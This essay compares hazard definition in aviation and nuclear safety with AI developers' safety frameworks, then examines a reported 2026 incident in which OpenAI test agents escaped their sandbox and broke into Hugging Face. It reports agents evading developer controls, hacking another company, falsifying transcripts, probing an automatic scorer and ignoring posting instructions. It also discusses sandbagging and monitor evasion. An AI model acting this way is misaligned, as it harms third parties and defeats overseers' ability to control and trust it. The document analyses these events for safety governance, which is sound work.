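On 15 January 2009 an Airbus A320 hit a flock of birds after taking off from LaGuardia Airport in New York and lost almost all thrust in both engines. The crew landed it on the Hudson River. All 155 people on board got out, five of them with serious injuries, according to the NTSB (2010).

According to SKYbrary's *A320, vicinity LaGuardia New York USA, 2009*, the captain took control about 12 seconds after the birds struck and called for the dual-engine-failure checklist five seconds later. The checklist's writers had assumed that the engines would fail at high altitude, where a crew has time to try restarting them because a glide from cruising height can last about 20 minutes. This aircraft climbed no higher than about 3,060 feet and was in the river about three and a half minutes after hitting the birds.

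The first officer began the first of the checklist's three parts, but the crew could not finish the checklist. The aircraft was also flying too slowly for the best chance of a restart. FAA's *Airbus SAS A320-214* explains that a pilot could normally dive to gain speed, but that this aircraft was too low to gain enough that way.

The handbook covered the failure of both engines, but not at an altitude too low to restart them. The NTSB found that the checklist "did not fully apply" but was still the best one available, and that using it followed the airline's procedures. It added that the pilots would have been more likely to complete a checklist written for low altitude.

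The captain started the auxiliary power unit, a small engine in the tail that supplies electricity, without waiting for the checklist. The NTSB later used this step as an example of why the order of critical items matters. In a short emergency, the crew may not reach an essential action near the end of a list.

The NTSB, which cannot make the rules itself, asked the FAA to require a checklist for losing both engines at low altitude and to have airlines adopt it. This would help the next crew in the same situation, but it only adds another event to the list. NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report* (2010) also recommended guidelines on checklist design that consider "opt outs or gates", points at which a crew can leave a checklist that does not suit the situation. These could help with events that nobody has listed. At one such gate, the crew might check whether the aircraft is high enough to attempt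 a restart and, if not, go straight to the steps for landing on water. The NTSB also wanted low-altitude engine failures included in training, partly to improve pilots' critical thinking and their ability to drop less urgent tasks.

Both luck and the crew's good decisions helped people survive. The aircraft carried slides that doubled as rafts because it was equipped for long flights over water, although, according to NTSB's *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010), this flight did not require them.

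### Conditions that nobody measures

A procedure organised around conditions to maintain depends less on a complete list of events. This approach suits a reactor core particularly well because many different faults damage the core in the same way, by letting it overheat, and operators can measure how close it is to overheating.

Emergency procedures still need to specify which harms to look for. At Three Mile Island, hot metal around the fuel reacted with steam to produce hydrogen. During licensing, the plant's owner had said that hydrogen would not reach significant levels for weeks after a large pipe break, and the NRC had agreed. The accident was a small leak, yet within ten hours enough hydrogen had built up for a burn or explosion that raised the pressure in the containment building by 28 pounds per square inch. The people managing the accident were unprepared for it. A procedure that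 protected only core cooling could have prevented the hydrogen by preventing the core damage, but it would not have included a check for hydrogen once the core was damaged.

The instruments also have to keep working outside the range their designers expected. Several at Three Mile Island went off the scale during the accident, and the flood at Fukushima Daiichi cut power to instruments that operators needed. Symptom-based procedures still depend on a written account of what can go wrong, because someone has to decide which signs to measure and how far the readings might go. Anyone who monitors an AI model for dangerous behaviour has to make the same decisions. EDF Energy describes emergency procedures that follow the state of the reactor rather than a named event, but they cover the accidents addressed in its safety case, and severe accidents come under a separate category of operation.

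## How AI developers define dangerous capabilities for evaluation

AI developers have to define hazards before most of the accidents they fear have happened, whereas chemical engineers can check a hazard list against decades of accidents. Developers publish their definitions in safety frameworks, which name dangerous capabilities and the safeguards each one requires. A dangerous capability is an ability of an AI model that could enable severe harm, such as breaking into well-defended computer networks without human help. A capability threshold is the level at which a company promises stronger safeguards. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that nine of the twelve companies that published frameworks after a 2024 summit in Seoul monitor only two to four kinds of risk.

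### From a feared harm to a safeguard

A company starts with a harm it fears and writes a threat model, an account of how an AI model could bring that harm about. This is much like a scenario in a chemical plant's hazard analysis. From the threat model the company works out what an AI model would have to be able to do, sets the threshold there, devises a test for it, and decides which safeguards to require above it. Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds for cyber capability:

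| Step | "High" | "Critical" |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Automation multiplies existing kinds of attack and upsets the balance between attackers and defenders | A lone attacker causes a catastrophe by hacking military or industrial systems, or OpenAI's own |
| Threshold | The model removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets | The model finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or carries out novel attacks when given only a general goal |
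| Safeguard | Security controls, protection against misuse before external release, and protection against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |

OpenAI tests each covered model before release with automated "scalable evaluations", and decides in advance what score would indicate danger. These tests measure stand-ins for the real capability, because it would be too dangerous to let a model attack, for example, a working power station. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and can ask for "deep dives", such as attacks by human experts. The group then makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leadership, which makes the decision. The framework's one worked example concerns biological weapons and follows five stages, from the first idea to the release of the weapon. A comparable cyber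 test might give the model a set of practice networks and count how many it breaks into.

One round of testing tends to understate what a model can do. OpenAI therefore tests a version that rarely refuses requests, gives it the best available tools, and still treats the result as a lower bound. Suppose a model breaks into a practice network in 20% of attempts. If the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 20 will succeed at least once about 99% of the time, but an evaluator who allows one attempt per network will report a 20% success rate.

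This chain can leave a hazard uncontrolled in the same four ways as at a chemical plant. A harm that is too small to count as severe is out of scope. If OpenAI's staff do not think of the path to a harm, they miss the hazard. If a model has the capability but the evaluators wrongly conclude that it falls below the threshold, they screen the hazard out. If they recognise the capability but the safeguards fail, the hazard is listed but not controlled.

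The wording of a threshold matters as much as the test. A model that could automate attacks on small clinics with outdated software might fail against "reasonably hardened" targets. OpenAI lists automating attacks on such targets only as one example of removing a bottleneck, so its Safety Advisory Group could still decide that the model is above the threshold, though another group reading the same sentence could decide that it is below.

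### The five conditions for a tracked category

OpenAI sets thresholds only for its three "tracked categories": biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (the ability to speed up AI research). A risk must meet five conditions to become a tracked category. The examples in the last column are hypothetical.

| Condition | What OpenAI requires | A harm it could exclude |
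|---|---|---|
| Plausible | An identifiable causal path to severe harm | A harm that nobody can yet explain step by step |
| Measurable | Tests that closely track the potential for harm | Emotional dependence that develops over months of conversation |
| Severe | Death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | An attack on hospital computers that kills 200 people |
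| Net new | An outcome that was out of reach with the tools of 2021, at that scale or cost or for that kind of attacker | A fraud that criminals already commit just as cheaply without AI |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Harm that people feel immediately, or that nobody can feasibly remedy | A gradual loss of trust in news that people could still reverse |

A risk has to meet all five conditions, so they exclude far more risks than any one of them would alone. If each condition admitted 80% of possible harms, independently of the others, about 33% would meet all five.

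The first condition is reasonable for a company that has to choose what to test, but it excludes the hazards that are hardest to foresee. Before the Buncefield explosion, a large petrol vapour cloud from a storage tank would probably have failed this condition in Britain, because planners did not consider that path to harm credible.

A definition of dangerous capabilities can exclude a grave risk simply because the risk is hard to study. OpenAI removed nuclear and radiological capability from its tracked categories in version 2 of its Preparedness Framework. It said that much of the expertise needed to build a nuclear weapon is classified, so the risk cannot be fully studied in the open. It also cited physical barriers, such as the difficulty of obtaining fissile material, so the risk may be less urgent than its severity suggests.

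Slow and diffuse harm tends to fail several conditions at once. Suppose a chatbot with 500 million users gravely damages the mental health of one user in 10,000. That is 50,000 people, enough to count as severe. But a trial before release would need about 30,000 users to have a 95% chance of including at least one case. Doctors would then have to distinguish that case from illness that would have occurred anyway. The harm might also build up over months and be reversible with treatment, in which case it would fail the fifth condition too.

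Harm that is slow but permanent meets OpenAI's fifth condition, which requires harm to be either immediate or permanent. But it is hard to know early enough that a harm will be permanent. By the time the evidence is clear, the company may have released several models that contributed to the harm.

"Net new" is the most open to interpretation of the five criteria because it depends on how narrowly someone describes the outcome. Sending a million fraudulent emails is not net new, since criminals could already do that in 2021. But a fraud that requires a million convincing personal conversations could be net new, because criminals could not hold that many for a few hundred dollars at the time.

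The fixed date in this condition is a strength because it keeps the baseline from shifting. Many developers instead compare a new model's risk with that of earlier or competing models. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) warns that shifting baselines can create a "boiling frog" dynamic, in which total risk rises without anyone noticing. If each of ten releases raised the risk by 5% over the one before, the total would rise by 63%, but each comparison with the previous model would show only 5%. A comparison with 2021 would show the whole increase.

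OpenAI partly gives up this advantage in another clause. If a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own. It would first have to confirm that this has happened, announce the change, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase overall risk. It would also have to keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

OpenAI dropped persuasion, which it had tracked under the first version, because, it wrote, persuasion risks do not fit the criteria and many of them need solutions at the level of society. Stelling and colleagues credit OpenAI for publishing criteria but point out that it does not explain how the excluded categories fail them. Persuasion might not be severe enough, or it might be too hard to measure or too slow, and OpenAI would need different evidence to reconsider in each case.

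OpenAI dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework but still covers harmful persuasion under its other rules. The company says it continues to study the subject, bans the use of its products to manipulate political views, and investigates influence operations.

### Risks with a name but no threshold

Some capabilities that fail the five conditions go into OpenAI's "research categories" instead. There are five:

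- long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a complete cyberattack, without human direction;
- sandbagging, or performing differently in tests than in real use, for example by hiding an ability;
- autonomous replication and adaptation, which includes surviving, copying itself, resisting shutdown and acquiring resources;
- undermining safeguards, for example by deceiving the people or the other models that monitor it;
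- nuclear and radiological capability.

OpenAI promises to develop threat models and tests for these and to share summaries of its findings where feasible, but it sets no level for any of them at which it would have to withhold a model. Most of these entries are closer to placeholders, and they would not count under the matching rule that treats a hazard as listed only if a reader could tell which safeguard to provide and where.

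Two of the categories lead to extra safeguards, but only for a model that has already reached High or Critical in a tracked category. If such a model is capable of long-range autonomy, OpenAI has to report on its safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour. If the model can also undermine safeguards, those safeguards have to be robust to that ability. A model that is very good at escaping its controls but falls below High in hacking, biology and AI research would trigger neither requirement.

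OpenAI's reason is that some of these abilities do not directly cause severe harm and matter mainly because they could weaken protection against the tracked risks. This makes sense if the tracked categories cover every way an escaped model could do serious damage. Otherwise, the hazard appears only in the research category.

Sandbagging is different because it can affect every other measurement. A model that deliberately fails a hacking test could stay below the cyber threshold and so avoid the safeguards. OpenAI proposes either finding a way of testing that overcomes the problem or assuming a conservative upper limit for what the model can do. The second option is sensible but hard to apply, because an evaluator who has seen only the poor performance has little to base an upper limit on.

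### Other developers and the European code

Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's lists differ from OpenAI's. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, set thresholds for AI research by models and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. It listed cyber operations only as a capability to investigate. A model could therefore have crossed OpenAI's High threshold for cyber while Anthropic had no formal cyber threshold. Anthropic released version 3 in February 2026, and Stelling and colleagues note that it moved away from the company's commitment to pause unilaterally.

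Google DeepMind has the broadest list of the twelve developers. Stelling and colleagues found that only its framework covers all four areas they looked for: cyber offence, CBRN weapons, harmful manipulation, and AI research and development. But they gave the company 10% for explaining what it leaves out, compared with 25% for Anthropic and 50% for OpenAI. They also criticised its reliance on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary".

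Developers of the most capable AI models can sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories have to assess four specified risks: CBRN weapons, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and loss of control. They also have to look for other large-scale risks, including those to public health, fundamental rights and society as a whole. These duties are broader than those under the US chemical rules, where a company could often stop once it had checked that its chemicals were not on the list.

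In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document to meet the requirements of this code and of a California law. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* does not replace the Preparedness Framework, and the two differ on several points:

| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Severe harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident |
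| Cyber capability | Two thresholds | Three tiers, the upper two worded much like the two thresholds |
| Manipulation | Left to other company rules | Included, but without tiers |
| Evading the developer's controls | Mainly a research category | Part of the definition of "loss of control" |

An attack on hospitals that killed 200 people would count as severe under the newer document but not under the older one, unless it also caused enormous economic damage or left thousands gravely injured. The same company can classify the same event in two ways, as happened at DeRidder under OSHA's rules and the plant's own gas test.

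The newer document defines loss of control as the inability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. This includes a model "evading the controls of a model developer or user" and autonomous conduct that would amount to murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. Hacking is not among those crimes, so that part of the definition would not cover a model that broke into another company's computers without stealing anything. The part about evading controls would cover it if the model had to escape OpenAI's controls to break in.

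A model that slipped past its controls once and left obvious traces would fit the definition but could still be in the lowest of the three loss-of-control tiers. To reach the second tier, a model has to match an expert human on complex, sustained tasks and "reliably evade detection" by a variety of evaluation methods. OpenAI says that these tiers, except those for self-improvement, are exploratory and may change substantially.

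A regulator can change a written definition without adding a test, as happened with manipulation. OpenAI returned manipulation to its list 13 months after dropping persuasion from the Preparedness Framework. But OpenAI argues that monitoring after release may address manipulation better than evaluations before release, and its approach to measuring manipulation is still at an early stage. OpenAI could be right about monitoring, since whether a message manipulates people depends heavily on who receives it and how often. But this approach also means that nobody has written down an evaluation result that would stop OpenAI from releasing a highly manipulative model.

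OpenAI says it has several structured processes for identifying risks, as the European code requires. The four categories it currently lists are exactly the four the code specifies, so on the public evidence, the general duty to identify risks has not yet added anything to its list. OpenAI may have found no other risks serious enough to add, or it may have described other findings only in the fuller version it gives to regulators.

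### Scoring the search for unknown risks

Stelling and colleagues did their study at SaferAI, an organisation that rates developers' risk management. They scored the twelve frameworks from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. The median was 18%.

One criterion is whether a company commits to looking for unknown risks before it releases a model. These can be new kinds of risk or new ways for a known kind of harm to occur. For full marks, a framework has to describe a dedicated process and explain why the people involved have enough time, access and expertise. The company's own search counts for 70% of the criterion and a search by outsiders for 30%.

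| Developer | Own search | Search by outsiders | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| G42 | 10% | 0% | 7% |
| NVIDIA | 10% | 0% | 7% |
| Anthropic, Cohere, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Even the three developers that scored above zero did little to earn those scores. Amazon and G42 indicated that red-teaming, in which experts try to provoke harmful behaviour, might reveal new risks. NVIDIA wrote that it may test for "emerging risks".

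Developers could raise most of their other scores by copying one another. A company that adopted the best practices found among the twelve would score 75% on governance and 54% overall, but only 10% on searching for unknown risks, because none of the twelve does this well.

These zeros have had little effect on the overall ranking. Risk identification makes up a quarter of the total score, and the search for unknown risks makes up a fifth of that, or 5% of the total. This weight seems low, given how many accidents in other industries came from hazards that analysts had missed, but a higher weight would barely have separated the developers, because nearly all of them failed.

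Stelling and colleagues score only published frameworks, so a score of 0% may not reflect the company's practice. They acknowledge that a company could do more in private than it promises in public. They note that Anthropic described open-ended red-teaming in 2022, but they gave no credit for it because they could not tell whether the practice had continued. Their scores for Anthropic apply to version 2.2 of its policy, not version 3.

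The line between 0% and 10% is also a matter of judgement. OpenAI says that it reviews its tracked categories periodically and when it learns significant new information. Another scorer might consider this a minimal mention of the subject and give it 10%, which would add half a point to OpenAI's total. The researchers disclose that SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, so G42's non-zero score, one of three, deserves some caution.

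Some developers do better at looking for new risks after release, which the study scores separately. Meta scored 63%, G42 and Cohere 25% each, OpenAI and Google DeepMind 10% each, and Anthropic 5%. Monitoring after release can catch a hazard that no one predicted, but by then the public is already exposed to it. This makes it especially inadequate for irreversible harm, which most worries the people who write these frameworks.

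### Hazards that depend on more than the model

A search for new capabilities would still leave out hazards that come from how people use a model. Ziosi and colleagues find that many frameworks concentrate on what a model can do and how it tends to behave, and are less systematic about what it is connected to and where people deploy it. Suppose a company gives one copy of a model access to a calendar and another access to the controls of a water treatment works. Both would score the same on a capability test, but only the second could contaminate a town's water supply.

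Lists of reactive chemicals have the same weakness. An AI developer cannot list every product that customers will build with its model. A customer knows more about its own use but may know much less about the model.

Ziosi and colleagues also examine two common aids to finding hazards, neither of which helps much with unprecedented events. Published lists of AI risks can help people notice what they have overlooked, but the lists can wrongly seem complete. Databases of past AI incidents depend largely on voluntary reports, so they tend to contain the incidents that attracted attention, which are not always the most likely or most severe.

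Feakins and colleagues find a similar gap in proposed safety cases for AI. Engineers normally begin a safety case by identifying hazards, but Feakins and colleagues write that it is still unclear which hazardous events AI developers should identify. Some proposals count only catastrophes, with thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. This definition leaves out sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear, even though it could reinforce bias or cause psychological harm.

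They also question whether a fault counts as a hazard only when it does enough damage. Suppose developers train a customer service model to close complaints quickly, and it learns to close them without solving the problem. The same kind of mistake could be catastrophic in a more capable model with more authority. If developers record the mistake only once it could cost billions of dollars, they lose the chance to study it while it does little damage.

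Feakins and colleagues also consider testing a finished model a poor substitute for managing hazards during its development. They draw a comparison with aviation, where engineers do not call an aircraft safe merely because it has not crashed in tests. They see a possible parallel between AI developers' safety levels and the "safety integrity levels" that engineers use to specify how reliable a protective system must be. However, the engineering levels are usually based on industry standards, while AI developers have set most of their own.

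*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) reports that developers mention workshops and discussions with experts but do not describe a systematic method of finding hazards. Mylius applied STPA to an imagined AI agent inside a developer's own company and concluded that the method can identify causes that a less structured analysis may miss.

### The case for a few narrow triggers

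The main defence of these frameworks is that they were never meant to cover every hazard. OpenAI's stated premise is that only "a limited number" of AI capabilities could pose new risks of severe harm. It says it set a high bar so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work deals with many lesser harms. NOPSEMA divides the work in a similar way but sets a lower bar. Its formal safety assessments cover only accidents that could kill more than one person, while OpenAI's threshold is thousands of deaths or grave injuries.

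A short list can also make each commitment stronger. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI says it reduced its capability levels to two, each with specific operational commitments, and dropped the labels "low" and "medium" because they played no part in its decisions.

False alarms are another reason to keep the list short. Suppose the test for each category has a 5% chance of flagging a harmless model. About 14% of harmless models would set off at least one alarm with three categories, and about 79% would with 30. If every alarm stopped a release, the company would soon come under pressure to raise the thresholds or ignore the results, and could then miss a real warning.

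The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) recommends thresholds and pre-release tests where the consequences could be widespread and hard to reverse, and sustained monitoring and early adjustment for effects that build up over time. On this view, OpenAI could be right to leave gradual manipulation out of its tracked categories, as long as someone is watching for it and has the power to act.

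These are good arguments for narrow triggers, but such triggers are supposed to be checkable by outsiders, and existing thresholds are only partly so. In Stelling and colleagues' study, no developer scored above 25% for stating thresholds in numbers. Terms such as "reasonably hardened" and "operationally relevant" leave a lot to the company's judgement, and OpenAI says that its decisions also reflect a holistic view of all the evidence. Such judgement is useful because automated tests are imperfect, but it makes it hard for a regulator to prove that a company broke its promise, even in California, where a developer can be fined for violating its own framework.

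Stelling and colleagues accept that flexibility may suit a document meant to help a company learn. Rigid rules written in 2025 could force a developer to keep running a test that no longer measures anything useful. But a document cannot easily be both a flexible internal guide and a firm public commitment, and they conclude that current frameworks are closer to internal guides.

A company can also rewrite its own triggers. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the ones for cyber capability. The final framework, published weeks later in August, no longer contained the thresholds. xAI may have had good technical reasons for the change, since a threshold can turn out to measure the wrong thing, but it removed specific thresholds that outsiders could have checked.

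## AI incidents of 2026 set against the definitions in force

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is an AI model with tools, such as a command line, that let it work through a task without a person directing each step. OpenAI had already named hacking ability and loss of control as hazards in its safety documents, so the break-in shows that a hazard can still occur after a company has written it down.

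### The break-in at Hugging Face

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model has to break into practice software and bring back a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI writes in its technical report on the incident that it ran the test in sandboxes (isolated computers) and switched off some safeguards so that the scores would show the models' full ability. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, but agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

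Some of the test's tasks were impossible. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised on an internal server. The agents reached the internet through that server on 8 July. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained credentials and some private data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI linked it to its own agents on 20 July and announced this the next day.

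Three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' messages and reasoning. They found that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). These figures are approximate because the researchers had to rely on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read most of the material.

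OpenAI emphasises that the agents were looking for solutions online. Wijk and colleagues differ slightly on the motive, and think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The agents had already worked out how to produce the flags, but they expected the scorer to check how they had got them. It did not, so the attack on Hugging Face was unnecessary. The difference matters for future threat models because hiding the answers more carefully would not stop agents that already have them.

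Other incidents came to light around the same time. Anthropic said it had found evidence that its own models breached real-world systems during evaluations, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. California alleges that OpenAI models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The Decoder reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents made by leading companies went against their users' wishes, escaped from tests or invented results. These incidents show that such events recur, but not how often, because nobody knows how many went unrecorded.

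### What the written definitions covered

Two OpenAI documents were in force in July: the Preparedness Framework of April 2025 and the Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026.

| What happened | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Agents found unknown flaws and broke into another company | Covered by the cyber thresholds | Covered by the cyber tiers |
| Agents escaped their sandbox | Mainly a research category, with no threshold | Part of the definition of loss of control |
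| Agents caused limited damage and no reported injuries | Far below severe harm | Apparently far below severe harm |

A capability threshold is supposed to trigger safeguards before anyone suffers severe harm, so it should apply to a dangerous model even if the model's first attack does little damage. The last row therefore doesn't show a flaw in the documents.

The research model appears to have had at least High cyber capability. One of the framework's examples of High is automating attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets, and OpenAI concludes that agents can attack "hardened production environments". It is less clear whether the model was Critical, which it could be in either of two ways. The first is to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, but a site for sharing datasets may not count as critical. The second is to carry out novel attacks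 on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. The agents came closer to this, since nobody directed the attack and they chose the target themselves.

The model's size was probably not an obstacle either. OpenAI notes that the Preparedness Framework, unlike the newer document, does not depend on the amount of computing used to train a model. In any case, the research model was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol.

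The wording did leave one gap, because the thresholds describe what a model can do and a group of agents carried out this attack. Wijk and colleagues found that agents on the message board reached milestones they could not have reached alone, often because some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments. Suppose each agent has a one in 1,000 chance of finding a way into a system. An evaluator who watches a single agent will almost certainly see it fail. If 700 agents try independently, there is about a 50% chance that at least one succeeds, and with a shared message board the others can then use the same opening. Testing agents in isolation would greatly underestimate such a model's capability.

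Under the newer document, OpenAI could have classified the break-in as loss of control and still put the model in the lowest tier. The break-in clearly fits the definition, since the agents evaded their developer's controls. But to reach the second tier, a model has to "reliably evade detection" by a variety of methods, and the evidence on this is mixed. OpenAI did not stop the agents between 8 and 19 July, but the monitors most likely to catch them were not running. Wijk and colleagues report that agents successfully falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, though only on a small scale.

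### The stage of development

The more serious gap was in when the safeguards applied. Under the Preparedness Framework, most safeguards for High capability begin only at external release or large-scale internal use, and only Critical capability halts development. A research model that nobody planned to release or had classed as Critical could therefore be trained and tested without those safeguards, although the framework's security controls applied earlier. OpenAI's promise to publish its findings with each frontier model release would not have produced a report on this model either.

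OpenAI uses tests such as ExploitGym to decide which safeguards a model needs, so it has to run them before it knows the answer. A chemist testing whether a mixture explodes has the same problem, and puts the mixture behind a blast shield first. OpenAI ran its test in a sandbox, but had few other safeguards in case the sandbox failed.

In its August post, OpenAI describes three weaknesses in its protection:

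- The instructions, filters and automatic reviewers that restrain its public products were not in use during the test.
- The monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour were not running on these evaluations.
- The sandbox depended on a server with flaws that nobody knew about.

OpenAI had a good reason to remove the filters, because refusals would hide how well the model can hack. But it could have measured the model's full ability with the monitors on, since a monitor that only watches and alerts a person doesn't change the score unless someone stops the run.

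OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the monitors were off because the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI may also have wanted to save computing, since the new monitoring adds about 20% to what a run needs. Either way, it in effect screened out the hazard before running the test that could have corrected its judgement.

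### Warnings before the attack

OpenAI's staff had several chances to stop the agents, as its two August accounts show:

| Date | What staff found | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using a message board, and forbidden internet access | The leaders who later handled the July alert did not learn how significant this was |
| 27 June | Suspicious network activity, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advised that stopping the run was not required |
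| 5 July | Agents had gained administrator access to the internal server | Took the server offline and rebuilt it; tests resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | Unusual use of the server's credentials | Began stopping the tests |

The June alert is the most informative, because the responders had correctly identified that an evaluation was using the server both as a message board and as a route into other parts of the network. They would have learned nothing more from a better definition of loss of control. They lacked a rule requiring the run to stop after such a finding.

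*OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) says that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on" the signs, and both descriptions fit. OpenAI says it built the sandbox's controls to prevent unauthorised network activity, so the escape was a listed hazard that the controls failed to stop. The message board is closer to a missed hazard, because OpenAI describes the coordination between agents as unexpected. The advice on 27 June in effect underrated a hazard that staff could already see.

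In a separate post from July, OpenAI described a persistent new model that often looked for ways to act outside its sandbox when earlier models would have stopped and returned to the user. The model was told to post some results only to the company's internal chat, but it followed the public benchmark's instructions and posted them publicly on the internet.

OpenAI argues that better monitoring would have been enough. When it replayed the recorded activity with its new system in place, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. That was more than 30 hours before the break-in. But OpenAI also says it improved its monitoring for this kind of behaviour with "the hindsight of our investigation". A system adjusted to catch one incident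 will do well on a recording of that incident. The replay shows that the signs were detectable, but not that the monitors available in early July would have detected them.

A later incident is better evidence about the monitoring system, because nobody knew about it in advance. In September a model in training used a network misconfiguration to reach the internet. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI was by then looking for this kind of escape, so the incident still does not show how the system would handle something new.

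CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports OpenAI's conclusion that the July incident was a failure of alignment (the model's tendency to do what its developers intend) as much as of security. That seems right about the causes. In the written documents, though, most of the failure was in control, and it was made worse by exempting early testing from the strongest safeguards. The definitions contributed less, mainly by not covering agents working together.

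Wijk and colleagues did not examine OpenAI's own investigation or its planned remedies, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. So the claims about safeguards and warnings depend almost entirely on OpenAI's own account. Many of them are admissions against its interest, so they are easier to believe than its claims about how well the new monitoring works.

### Astra and the Critical threshold

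A written threshold did trigger safeguards in August. OpenAI's next model, Astra, performed well enough in preliminary tests that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capability. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) lists the safeguards, including isolated test environments, tighter limits on network access, stronger protection for the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and monitoring for risky actions. OpenAI paused any work on Astra that did not meet the new requirements and planned to have government agencies and independent organisations test the model before release.

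OpenAI did all this before deciding that Astra was Critical. Acting when a company cannot rule out a danger is much safer than waiting for proof, especially since tests tend to understate what a model can do. OpenAI confirmed the Critical classification on 1 September and began a limited release two days later.

The timing of this case weakens it as evidence. OpenAI raised the alarm about Astra less than three weeks after admitting that its agents had attacked another company, when it had strong reason to be careful. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives the incident and the evidence about Astra as separate reasons for strengthening OpenAI's safeguards. Outsiders cannot tell how much the company would have done in response to the evidence about Astra alone.

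The threshold also applied to one model at a time. OpenAI stresses that Astra had no part in the attack on Hugging Face. But on 19 July, agents running on a different model from the same family regained administrator access to OpenAI's internal server, then took control of part of its research infrastructure. That model's later training differed from Astra's, and OpenAI did not intend to release it. Safeguards that begin when a future product reaches a threshold can come too late for experimental models in the same family.

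### Rewriting the framework

On 18 August OpenAI said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) explains that OpenAI's models were close to the framework's critical thresholds or had already met them, and that OpenAI had written most of it in 2023. A threshold could be fairly vague without causing trouble when it looked remote in 2023, but once a model may have crossed it, staff need to know exactly what has to stop and who can restart it.

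OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version by 18 November, three months later, but it had changed many of its practices. It now requires monitoring of the model's reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning (training by reward) or in evaluations. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This reverses the presumption of 27 June, when the run continued because nobody had shown that it needed to stop. The reversal is probably the most useful of the changes, and it did not require a new definition.

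In September, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documents, modeled on the safety cases used in other hazardous industries, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says that a framework to codify the practice is still in progress.

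OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, addresses the gap in timing. It divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. OpenAI says it should not rely on sandboxing alone and that frontier training should take place without live internet access. It has teams of its strongest models try to escape or to contact agents they should be isolated from. OpenAI also says it is holding back GPT-6.1 Astra until the model meets the company's safety standards.

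The same post describes how OpenAI responded to the September escape. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days and has built a control that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of a stop order. An 11-day stop after a brief and limited escape is a far stronger reaction than the one in June. But OpenAI can abandon the new rules more easily while they are only in a blog post, because a California developer can be fined for breaking its published framework.

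### "Critical safety incident" in California

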